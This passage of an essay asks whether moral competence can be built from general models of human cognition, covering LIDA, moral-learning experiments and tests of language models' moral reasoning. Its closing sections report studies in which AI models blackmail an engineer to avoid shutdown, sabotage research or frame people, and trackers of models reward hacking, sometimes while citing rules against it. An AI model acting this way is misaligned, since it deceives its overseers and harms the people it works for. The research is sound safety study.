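To find out whether someone can be good at prudence and bad at moral judgement, or the reverse, researchers would have to test the same people on both, and ask for their own moral opinions rather than society's. They would also need to record how people behave when something is at stake, since nobody could have told from EVR's answers on paper how he lived. For now, there is fairly good evidence that people can know the moral rules without caring about them, but much less that anyone's moral reasoning fails while the rest of their practical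 reasoning is sound. Ruth's manager would be a better test case than most prisoners, provided he has looked after his own interests as carefully as he forged the inspection.

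## Can moral competence be built from a model of general human cognition?

If Ruth needs no special moral faculty to see what is wrong with a forged inspection, perhaps a machine would not need one either. In that case, an engineer could model moral thinking by modeling how people think in general. Researchers have tried several versions of this idea.

People who build such a model might be aiming at either moral performance or moral competence. Moral performance is giving morally acceptable answers, and moral competence is giving them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. For example, a program might refuse to certify a lift because the inspector has left a box blank. That answer is acceptable, but the program would certify the lift as soon as the manager typed a false figure into the box. A competent inspector refuses because somebody could get hurt, so she also refuses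 when the form is complete but the brakes are worn.

### A model of the whole mind

The clearest statement of the project is Wallach, Franklin and Allen's 2010 paper *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, which argued that people can make many moral decisions with the mechanisms they use for decisions in general. The paper used LIDA, a model of human cognition that Stan Franklin's group had developed from a program that found US sailors their next posts. LIDA follows the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, which holds that the mind consists of many specialised processes competing for attention. The winning process's contents go out to all the others and, according to the theory, are what the person is conscious of.

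LIDA runs in cycles. Suppose that Ruth's mind works this way and that she has just opened the file on the lift:

1. She perceives the page and recognises a column of brake measurements.
2. The figures call up memories, including last year's nearly identical figures. Small subprograms combine what she perceives and remembers into a model of her situation.
3. The model contains too much to deal with at once. Other subprograms, called attention codelets, each push part of it forward, so the odd figures compete with a ringing phone and the thought of lunch.
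4. The system broadcasts the winner to its other parts, including a memory of which actions suit which situations.
5. It selects one action and carries it out. The action may be internal, such as trying to remember who signed the form.

A cycle takes about 300 milliseconds, and cycles overlap, so a person gets through five to ten a second. Deliberation takes many cycles.

Feelings supply all of LIDA's motivation. Each feeling is positive or negative and can be strong or weak. A feeling attached to part of the situation helps draw attention to that part, makes certain actions more likely, and affects how much the system learns. If Ruth is afraid for the tenants, she is more likely to attend to the figures instead of lunch.

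### Orange juice and stolen software

For harder decisions, LIDA uses William James's account of deliberation as a contest between thoughts. In the paper's first example, which is about thirst, one codelet proposes orange juice and another objects that it is too sweet. A third proposes beer, and a fourth objects that it is too early in the day. Then a supporter adds that orange juice is nutritious.

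A timer starts when a proposal comes to mind. An objection stops and resets it, and a supporting thought or a new proposal starts it again. If the timer runs out before an objection comes up, the system normally acts on the proposal. Each restart allows a little less time, and each thought grows weaker every time it gets attention, to keep the argument from going on forever.

The moral example works in the same way. A worker wants to copy Photoshop, an expensive program her employer has licensed, onto her home computer. Because she associates copying with stealing, the proposal activates a rule against stealing in her memory. An objector brings the thought "that would be stealing" to her attention, and the timer stops. A supporter answers that she would use the program for work, an objector replies that she would also use it for herself, and the dialogue trails off without a verdict.

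If the rule keeps coming up in similar cases, LIDA can form a narrower rule against copying unlicensed software and link it to unpleasant feelings. Eventually this narrower rule stops the proposal from arising at all, much as a stored aversion to an action would in Cushman's (2013) model.

The process that settles what to drink can also handle a dispute about theft, which illustrates the mechanism claim well. But LIDA processes "too sweet" and "stealing" in the same way. The outcome depends on how strong each thought is, how quickly it fades and how much time is left. If the worker badly wants the program and has only a faint aversion to stealing, she will copy it without any malfunction in LIDA.

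Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that LIDA is "morally neutral". It might act on a strong impulse without considering anyone else, and the feelings it acquires might include prejudice against outsiders. They also accept that some moral decisions may need further mechanisms, or altered versions of the ones they describe. Designers would have to create attention codelets that detect morally relevant facts, such as a person's facial expression. LIDA also had no way to represent other people's beliefs or intentions, which people rely on heavily when they judge one another.

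A defender can reply that the human brain is morally neutral too. Ruth and her manager have the same kind of brain, but they differ in what they have learned to care about. In a later paper, *Consciousness and Ethics*, Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011) similarly say that a LIDA agent, like a young adult, would need much experience to become sensitive to moral considerations and to learn how to weigh them.

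That is fair, but it makes the agent's upbringing as important as its design, and LIDA's learning process does not determine what that upbringing should be. After acting, LIDA compares the result with what it expected, and a discrepancy changes how it acts next time. If the worker expected to save money by copying Photoshop, and she did, there is no discrepancy to learn from. According to the 2010 paper, this process can lead to moral development in an agent that already takes moral considerations into account when it acts and forms expectations.

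### What became of the programme

In 2011, Wallach and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had fully implemented LIDA or any other model of general intelligence. Tamas Madl and Franklin later built a simulated LIDA agent that cares for patients. For example, if one patient calls while the agent is feeding another, it has to decide whether to finish the feeding first, depending on whether the call is urgent. Madl and Franklin gave the agent simple constraints because they found complete ethical theories too difficult to implement, and they reported no formal evaluation. *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?*, a bachelor's thesis by Hajdas (2025), reviews the agent along with eight other moral systems based on models of cognition.

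Each of the nine systems used a different architecture, so none built directly on another. Most could do very little. For example, one robot would not take photographs in a washroom. Another agent succeeded if it carried a green key back to base without picking up a yellow one, which its designers had defined as the immoral choice.

Three of the projects tried to reproduce human moral thinking, faults included, and these did somewhat better. Bretz and Sun built two models of how people judge trolley problems. The one that set emotion against reason only partly matched people's answers, while the one based on a range of human motives reproduced all the main patterns. Only one of the nine systems adapted its moral norms over time. In that simulation, an agent learned from the consequences of its actions not to eat apples that belonged to someone else. It never faced any other kind of moral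 problem, and its designer had written the consequences into the simulation.

Hajdas concludes that such models support only small experiments so far. The review left out neural networks, which most of the field had turned to by then.

### Can ordinary learning supply the content?

If LIDA needs moral training like a child's, perhaps ordinary learning can provide both the moral content and the skill. Railton (2017) argues in *Moral Learning* that it can, and that children don't need the kind of innate moral faculty that Hauser and Mikhail proposed.

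Railton starts from six features of a moral point of view that he thinks rival theories of right and wrong share. Such a point of view is impartial, general and consistent, does not appeal to special authority, and guides thought and action. Science also has these five features. The sixth is a direct concern with harm and benefit to anyone affected. If ordinary learning leads children to evaluate people in a way that has all six features, they have learned something moral without a special moral faculty.

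His model is a rat learning a maze. The rat's brain represents where things are relative to the rat, but also forms a map that does not depend on where the rat is standing. While the rat rests, activity in its brain runs through routes on this map, including shortcuts it has never taken. When the rat comes to a junction, activity runs ahead down each alternative path.

Railton thinks that children map people in a similar way. To predict what an adult will do, a child has to represent what the adult wants and what would hurt or help her, regardless of what the child wants. Even a child who is an aunt's favourite today has reason to notice that she has favourites, because tomorrow she may prefer a cousin. An impartial view of other people could therefore begin as a way to predict them.

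Railton supports this with experiments on young children. As children get older, they become more likely to believe a reliable stranger over a familiar but unreliable carer. In another experiment, babies watched one puppet help another climb a hill and a third puppet block the climber, and they preferred the helper. This result is less secure than it seemed in 2017, because dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment in the ManyBabies project and found no such preference.

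Getting from representing harm to caring about it is harder. A con artist needs to understand very well what other people want and fear, but can do so without caring about them. Railton recognises this, and looks for signs that babies care about others for their own sake. He reports that at nine or ten months, babies who see someone in distress begin to pay more attention to that person than to their own upset.

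This evidence is relevant, but it suggests that ordinary learning leads to moral concern in a creature that already tends to respond to other people's feelings. Blair's account of psychopaths also implies that someone who responds weakly to other people's distress will learn less from it. Railton accepts that all learning has unlearned starting points and rejects only detailed innate knowledge. That may be enough to answer Hauser, but it doesn't solve the engineer's problem. Hungry rats find food rewarding because they evolved to, but a machine has no evolved rewards, so somebody has to choose them.

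### Learning when to follow a rule

A narrower project models how people learn which way of making moral decisions to trust. A 2023 workshop paper, *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture*, describes a model that learns how much weight to give to moral rules and how much to cost–benefit reasoning, and suggests using it to make AI systems safer. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) tested the idea in four experiments with 2,328 people, reported in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*.

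One version of their model estimates how often each strategy turns out well. Suppose Ruth starts by imagining one good result and one bad result for each strategy, which gives each a 50 per cent chance of success. She then breaks a rule for the greater good three times and is pleased with what happens each time. She has now counted four good results out of five for cost–benefit reasoning, or 80 per cent. Next she follows a rule and regrets it, which leaves one good result out of three for rules, or 33 per cent. In her next dilemma she is more likely to weigh costs and benefits, even if it has nothing to do with the earlier ones. Ruth has learned the value of a way of deciding, whereas a person in Cushman's model learns the value of particular actions, such as pushing people.

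Participants faced 13 dilemmas based on real events, such as whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. After each choice they read what happened next. For one group, the cost–benefit option always turned out well and the rule option badly, and for the other group the outcomes were reversed. In the first experiment, the share choosing the cost–benefit option rose from 52 per cent in the first dilemma to 68 per cent in the last in the group where it turned out well, and fell from 56 to 44 per cent in the group where it turned out badly.

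In the second experiment, learning about strategies best explained the choices of 89 per cent of the first group but only 28 per cent of the second. Most of the others seemed to learn whether to act or to hold back. Maier and colleagues suggest that the groups differed because cost–benefit reasoning is a single strategy, whereas "tell the truth" and "do not kill" are separate rules, and a good result from following one is little evidence about the other.

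Some of the learning carried over to real donations. Participants in the second experiment divided £200 between two charities. One promoted trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research, and the other supported conventional medical research. People who had seen cost–benefit reasoning succeed gave the first charity £98 on average, and those who had seen rule-following succeed gave it £87. The third experiment had about twice as many participants, but donations did not differ significantly overall. The effect did appear among participants who seemed to have learned about strategies, both in that experiment and in the fourth, where participants donated about two hours later in what looked like an unrelated study.

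This is much better evidence than LIDA had, because the researchers compared the model with a large number of human choices. It also supports the mechanism claim, since psychologists have found that people learn about strategies in the same way when they handle money or do mental arithmetic. But the researchers wrote the outcomes, and each participant decided how good or bad they were. Maier and colleagues say that this sidesteps the question of how people tell a morally good outcome from a bad one. If Ruth's manager judged outcomes by his own profit, he would learn just as efficiently whether following rules was profitable. An engineer using the model would first have to decide how the machine should evaluate outcomes.

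Moral learning also depends on attention. UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Falk Lieder, reports that people who attend to how their past actions affected distant strangers learn to take more account of them. Two people could therefore see the same results and draw different moral lessons because they attended to different victims. LIDA has the same problem, since its designers said that someone would have to design codelets that detect what matters morally.

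### Shortcuts to an agreement

In *Resource Rational Contractualism*, Sydney Levine and colleagues propose that moral thinking serves to guide people with conflicting interests towards agreements that benefit everyone. People don't have time to negotiate every encounter, so they estimate how an action will affect others, or treat some actions as wrong in themselves. These shortcuts usually come close to what the people involved would have agreed to.

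Suppose Ruth is waiting in a queue at a café. She could consider what everyone in it would accept, but it is quicker to follow the rule that people wait their turn. If a man staggers in choking and asks for water, she can see at once that nobody in the queue would insist on the rule. On this theory, she is using a different method to work towards the same agreement, rather than switching to another kind of morality.

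The idea that people use shortcuts to save effort applies to any kind of thinking, including choosing a chess move or a train. But the agreement that the shortcuts are meant to reach is a moral ideal, which Levine and colleagues have built into the theory. They offer the theory as a way of understanding familiar findings about moral judgement, and it might do that very well without showing that people ought to aim at such agreements. Anyone who built a machine on the theory would also have to decide whose agreement counts. Gauthier's bargain left out animals and people with nothing to offer, and a program that simulates negotiations will leave them out too unless someone includes them.

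### Training on judgements and training on choices

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained Delphi, a language model released in 2021, directly on about 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations, most of them collected from workers in the United States. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as acceptable, and killing one to please your child as wrong. Human evaluators agreed with more than 90 per cent of its answers to new questions. But people who tried it online soon got it to answer that genocide was acceptable if it would make everybody happy.

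The researchers tested Delphi's moral judgement directly and did not try to model general cognition. Delphi learned moral content from examples, so its answers tended to reflect the opinions of the people who had supplied the examples. Its success shows that a machine can answer many moral questions well by learning this way. The genocide answer suggests that Delphi had often learned which phrases go with approval without learning why, though people also say foolish things when a question is cleverly worded.

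Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, comes closer to modelling human thinking in general. They further trained Meta's language model Llama on more than ten million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, including gambling, memory and learning tasks. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did. It could also still predict choices when the researchers changed the story around a task. Some psychologists doubt that a program that predicts people's choices must think the way people do.

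The researchers also tested Centaur on kinds of experiment missing from its additional training, including one on moral decisions, and reported that it captured people's choices there too. This doesn't settle whether a model of general cognition also yields moral thinking, because Llama had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it full of moral opinion. Centaur may not have learned anything about morality from the gambling and memory tasks. To find out, researchers would need a model trained on text without moral language, which would be hard to build. A correct prediction also counts as a success for Centaur even when the person chose badly.

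### Where the weights come from

Suppose two programs decide whether to report the failing lift. They perceive, remember and compare in the same way, and both count the £30,000 that reporting would cost. One values the tenant's leg at £200,000 and reports the lift, while the other values it at £20,000 and does not. We could not learn from a complete description of their shared machinery which program is right, or even that the leg ought to count at all. Somebody has to provide that information, either by writing it in or by choosing the data the program learns it from.

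General machinery does not determine how much legroom is worth on a flight or how much a tenant's leg should count, but the answer is harder to find in the moral case. A program can still help Ruth book a flight because it can ask how much she would pay for legroom, and her answer largely settles the matter. The program at her firm cannot find out how much a tenant's leg should count by asking the manager what he prefers.

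Kant would deny that there is a gap between reasoning well and being moral. If correct practical reasoning by itself required people to be moral, a machine that reasoned perfectly would work out what to take into account without being told. But the arguments for this view are incomplete. Even if they succeeded, engineers would need a model of perfect reasoning, and LIDA and Centaur are models of how people actually think.

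## Would a faithful copy of human thinking judge well?

An engineer who does not know how much a tenant's leg should count could copy the answer from people. Her program would then care about legs, jobs and promises about as much as an ordinary person does. A short argument suggests that it would sometimes judge badly:

1. A model of human thinking is faithful if it reproduces how people think.
2. People's moral thinking contains errors.
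3. So a faithful model reproduces those errors.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about mathematics. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would be a bad calculator, because it would repeat their mistakes. For example, it might answer that 6 divided by a half is 3 instead of 12, because of the common belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

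### Errors that philosophers make too

Mathematicians can prove that an answer is correct, but people disagree about which moral answers are right. Even when we don't know the right answer, we may still be able to show that somebody has made a moral error.

In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman published an experiment in which people judged hypothetical cases, including versions of the trolley problem, in different orders. The order affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers went on to endorse. In a later experiment, order had no less effect on philosophers who called themselves experts on these issues, or on people who had to stop and reflect before answering.

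If a philosopher's verdict on pulling the switch changes with the order in which she reads the cases, one of her verdicts must be wrong, unless the order affects what people may do to the workers on the track.

People also judge differently when they are distracted. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, cite experiments in which adults who were doing a second mental task gave less weight to intentions and more to outcomes, as young children do. If Ruth is on the phone when she hears that a colleague's honest mistake has injured someone, she may blame him more than she would if she weren't distracted.

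None of this makes people incompetent. Ruth makes mistakes, but her neighbours would sensibly trust her to inspect their lift, and they could trust a copy of her just as much. Using many copies would be riskier than using many different inspectors, because the copies would tend to miss the same things, while one inspector may catch what another has missed.

The argument also depends on what people want the program to do. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish predicting how a population's judgements will divide from deriving a judgement from a moral theory with a valid justification. If 60 per cent of people would excuse Ruth for keeping quiet about the lift, a program can predict that figure without being able to justify either answer. Another program might reason validly from Kant's principles and disagree with the majority. A faithful copy of human thinking should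 be good at predicting people's judgements but may be poor at deriving judgements from a theory. Even a valid derivation can lead to a wrong judgement if the theory is wrong.

### Copying the corrections

A defender of the copying project can reply that people also correct themselves. Ruth may notice that she blamed her manager for something she excused in a friend, and change her mind about one of them. A faithful model would include this ability.

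*Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) proposes to build on reflective equilibrium, a method of making one's considered judgements and principles fit together. Suppose Ruth judges that her manager was wrong to sign for a lift inspection nobody had made, but also believes that a false signature is wrong only if somebody gets hurt. If nobody gets hurt, her judgement and her principle conflict. She could give up the judgement, but she is surer of it than of the principle, so she changes the principle to cover risks as well as injuries. She then tries the new principle on other cases, such as a colleague who puts yesterday's date on a form, and continues until nothing conflicts.

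Awad and colleagues want a computational version of this method both to help engineers build ethical AI systems and to describe human moral judgement. These goals can conflict, because a description of human judgement has to include order effects, but an engineer would want to leave them out.

*Limitations of Computational Morality* calls the proposal misguided unless it comes with an analysis of the moral concepts involved, though it grants that reflective equilibrium has the advantage of requiring no moral stance in advance. But without such a stance, a person can start from terrible judgements and make them coherent. A Roman slave owner could have found principles that fitted everything he thought about slaves. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results also raise the worry that a philosopher's verdicts and principles may fit together perfectly and still both depend on the order in which she happened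 to consider the cases.

A program could guard against this accident better than a person can. Ruth cannot forget a case she has just read, but a program can start afresh, judge the same cases in the opposite order and flag any verdict that changes. This would improve on human thinking, so the program would no longer be a faithful copy. Its designers would also have to decide which differences should not affect a verdict. That is easy to decide for the order of the cases, but people disagree about whether it matters that a victim is a relative or lives far away.

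### Copying how judgement grows

Kanwal and colleagues accept that imitating human judgements risks reproducing human limits. They suggest instead copying the way moral capacity grows with a person's resources. They divide that capacity into moral breadth, which is how many people, groups and periods of time someone considers, and moral depth, which is how far she works through the consequences. Time and memory are limited, so a person who considers more people usually has to think less about each.

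In their formal model, everyone who matters is a point in a network, and a link between two points means that one affects the other. Breadth is the number of points plus the number of links. If Ruth treats the tenants as one group, she has three points (her manager, herself and the tenants) and two links (from her manager to her and from her to the tenants), so her breadth is 3 + 2 = 5. But she then has to treat all the tenants alike, so she cannot plan to warn the one who uses the lift most.

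Depth is the number of steps she looks ahead. The value of a course of action is

*U*₀ + *γU*₁ + *γ*²*U*₂ + …

where *U* measures how well things are going at each step, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. Suppose *γ* is 0.9. Reporting the lift costs 2 units of welfare at once. Keeping quiet costs nothing until step 3, when the lift falls and the cost is 10.

| Steps Ruth looks ahead | Value of reporting | Value of keeping quiet |
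|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | −10 × 0.9³ = −7.29 |

Ruth keeps quiet if she looks two steps ahead but reports if she looks three. Kanwal and colleagues call the loss from limited reasoning "moral regret", and in this case it is 5.29. On their view, two people with the same values can disagree because one has considered more people and the other has looked further ahead.

The model explains some moral mistakes well, but someone still has to supply *U*, because Kanwal and colleagues do not argue for any particular values. Even choosing *γ* involves a moral choice. Sidgwick thought the date of a good is not in itself a reason to care less about it, so he would have objected to giving the loss of the tenant's leg less weight because it happens later.

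It is also doubtful that people's judgement improves because their capacity grows. Children consider more people and more points of view as they grow up, but adults are also teaching them to do so. Psychopaths usually have normal intelligence, and it does not make them care about their victims.

### How would anyone recognise competence?

Both replies call for a program that judges better than people do, so checking whether it agrees with people would not be enough. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, describes a *Nature* article in which Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues discuss better tests for language models, the programs behind chatbots. Many people now prefer a language model's ethical reasoning to other people's, and even to that of the *New York Times* ethics column. But May says a model can perform well without understanding, so Haas and colleagues want tests of moral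 competence as well as moral performance.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction between competence and performance to Chomsky. For him, competence is a speaker's knowledge of her language, and performance is her use of it on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may muddle a sentence although she knows the grammar. This suggests another answer to the argument about copying errors. If order effects are like such slips, a model could copy people's moral competence without them, just as a grammar of English leaves out slips of the tongue. But some moral errors are probably not slips, because speakers can usually correct a slip when they think about what they said, whereas time to think did not help Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants.

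Haas and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which a model performs well without being morally competent. They describe three obstacles to finding out whether a model has that competence.

One is the facsimile problem. Language models are trained on huge amounts of text, including the standard moral dilemmas and what philosophers have written about them, so a thoughtful answer may only imitate somebody else's reasoning. Testers therefore need cases that don't appear in that text. One of the article's cases involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

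Another obstacle is that moral and non-moral considerations are mixed together. Lying to one's husband is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Testers can change one detail at a time to check whether a judge's verdict changes only when it should.

The last obstacle is pluralism. Moral norms vary between cultures, and Haas and colleagues think that testers around the world may have to develop their own evaluations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes how a model can answer from several incompatible moral views without holding any of them steadily. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models agreed with people on dilemmas where most people agree, but did not reproduce the range of opinion on divisive ones. That is a serious fault in a copy of human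 thinking, but less clearly one in a judge, who can have a reasonable view of a divisive case without reproducing everybody else's.

### The same case in different words

Haas and colleagues also want testers to reword their questions, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tried rewording with nine leading models. In one of its three scenarios, an AI agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will do harm.

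The researchers did not say which choice was right. They wrote five versions with the same facts in different words, and varied the harm from a contained leak to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They then checked four things:

- whether the model kept to its choice when only the wording changed;
- whether its choices moved in one direction, if at all, as the harm grew;
- whether it chose predictably, and not as if it were tossing a coin;
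- whether it took an option that everyone affected preferred and every authority allowed.

Each model made 10,500 decisions across the three scenarios, and no model was coherent in all three. In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points.

The models' sensitivity to wording resembles people's sensitivity to order. Libert and colleagues conclude that such agents are not yet the kind of thing that anyone can align with human values. That seems too strong, since people's verdicts also shift for bad reasons, yet people still learn values from their parents. The researchers did not give the test to people, so we don't know how Ruth would do. The test is also better at exposing incompetence than at establishing competence, because an agent that always waited for permission, however many children were in danger, would pass the first three checks.

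### Noticing what matters

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers that evaluated language models' ethical competence. The vast majority used tidy cases in which the morally relevant facts were already prominent. Such a case might include the sentence "Her manager forged the inspection" rather than "Her manager completed the form on Tuesday, while the painters had the lift switched off", which would require the reader to notice what is wrong.

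Kilov and colleagues tested whether this makes a difference. They asked six language models and 22 members of the public to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weight them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. In the first experiment, 590 other people compared pairs of answers to 12 published cases. The researchers used these comparisons to calculate how likely a rater was to prefer each model's answer to the public's. For picking out relevant features, GPT-4o's answer had a 58 per cent chance of being preferred. Four of the six models did significantly better than the public on this task, and none did significantly worse on any task.

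For the second experiment, the researchers made 12 new cases from everyday stories, removed morally loaded words, and left the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Three of the models now did significantly worse than the public at picking out the relevant facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, so its chance of beating the public's answer fell from 53 to 41 per cent. Two models were also worse at weighting the features. The models did not differ significantly from the public in how well they explained the features or reached a conclusion. The researchers also recruited professional philosophers, who did no better than the public on any task.

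These results suggest that the models reasoned fairly well about a moral problem once they had identified it. But the comparison slightly favored the humans, because the researchers used the best of several human answers to each case. Most of the raters in the first experiment lived in North America and most in the second lived in Britain, which may also have affected the results. The six models are now old. The raters were also ordinary people, so the experiments measured how good the answers seemed to people who make the errors a better judge should avoid.

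Seth Lazar, who worked on both experiments, has since drawn a more favourable conclusion from other data. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) present the set in *MoReBench* as a test of how models reason as well as what they conclude. For each dilemma, experts wrote a checklist of points that a good analysis should cover, and strong models typically scored between 60 and 75 per cent.

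Zhu and Lazar thought this was a poor comparison, because nobody mentions every relevant point in a single answer. They asked models to write checklists too, and measured how much of the experts' checklists the models' checklists covered in 100 cases.

| Model | Score for its own checklist | Score for its open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
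| LLaMA 3.2 3B (a small model) | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the experts' points broke MoReBench's rule that a point should suit most good answers, not just one line of argument. For example, a checklist might require an answer to mention the tenant's injury and also explain exactly how it outweighs Ruth's wages. After they had such points rewritten in more general terms, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

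The first finding is good evidence that models can identify far more of what matters morally than they include in their open answers. The second is weaker evidence, because a more general point is easier to satisfy and GPT-5.4 classified which points were too specific. Oddly, a very small model also covered almost as much as the best ones, perhaps because a long list of standard considerations will cover most of any expert's checklist. The models' lists contained more than twice as many points of their own as the experts' lists did, but much of the surplus was about how to frame the problem or what practical steps to take. On consequences, harms and benefits, the experts' lists had slightly more points of their own (917 to 878).

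Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas and say their results do not settle whether models judge for the right reasons. These limits make the two studies easy to reconcile. A lift inspector first has to notice that there is a moral problem, whereas anyone who has to write a moral checklist already knows there is one.

### From good advice to good conduct

Damasio's patient EVR gave sophisticated answers to moral and practical questions but could not manage his own life. A language model that analyses dilemmas well might likewise behave badly when it has a task of its own.

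Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied the connection at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They put models in fictional situations where doing wrong would serve a goal. In one, the model can avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer about an affair. In others, it can sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing in 22 per cent of the trials on average.

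The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resists similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then used examples in which the AI also discusses the ethics of its choice, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

In the most interesting training data, a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, but the AI itself faces no temptation. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of one) worked about as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test, and brought the rate close to zero. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19 per cent.

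The model trained on advice also did better in a broader check for misbehaviour than models trained on examples like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this narrower training, on situations like the blackmail case. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. In Haas's terms, its performance on the test had improved more than its competence.

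These experiments are the best evidence here that learning to reason well about other people's dilemmas can improve conduct. They do not show that the model acts well because of its reasons. Fictional stories about admirable AIs also reduced misbehaviour, so the advice may have worked by giving the model a better character to imitate. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and they do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

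Researchers call it reward hacking when a model cheats this way, getting a good score without doing the task, much as Ruth's manager completed the form without inspecting the lift. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker in December that measures reward hacking among other risks. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places.

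CheatBench, a similar test from the Center for AI Safety, gave different figures. Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11 per cent chance of cheating and the next best model 39 per cent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. But both tests found very large differences between capable models, which counts against the hope that models will behave better simply because they become more capable.

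MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that AI agents sometimes cheat even while mentioning in their reasoning an instruction not to. It also quotes a finding that 72 per cent of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, which often presented the cheating as legitimate problem-solving. An agent that mentions the rule and breaks it resembles a person who knows what is wrong and does not care, while one that mistakes cheating for a clever solution may not have seen that anything was wrong.

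Neither cheating test measured moral reasoning, so they cannot show directly that good reasoners cheat, but their results can be roughly compared with Zhu and Lazar's. With the rewritten checklists, all 13 models that Zhu and Lazar tested scored between 84 and 92 per cent, including Gemini 3 Flash at 87.5. The newer versions that Gray Swan tested had cheating rates from under 1 per cent to over 60. If the newer models analyse dilemmas at least as well as the older ones, differences in moral analysis are too small to explain why some cheat so much more than others.
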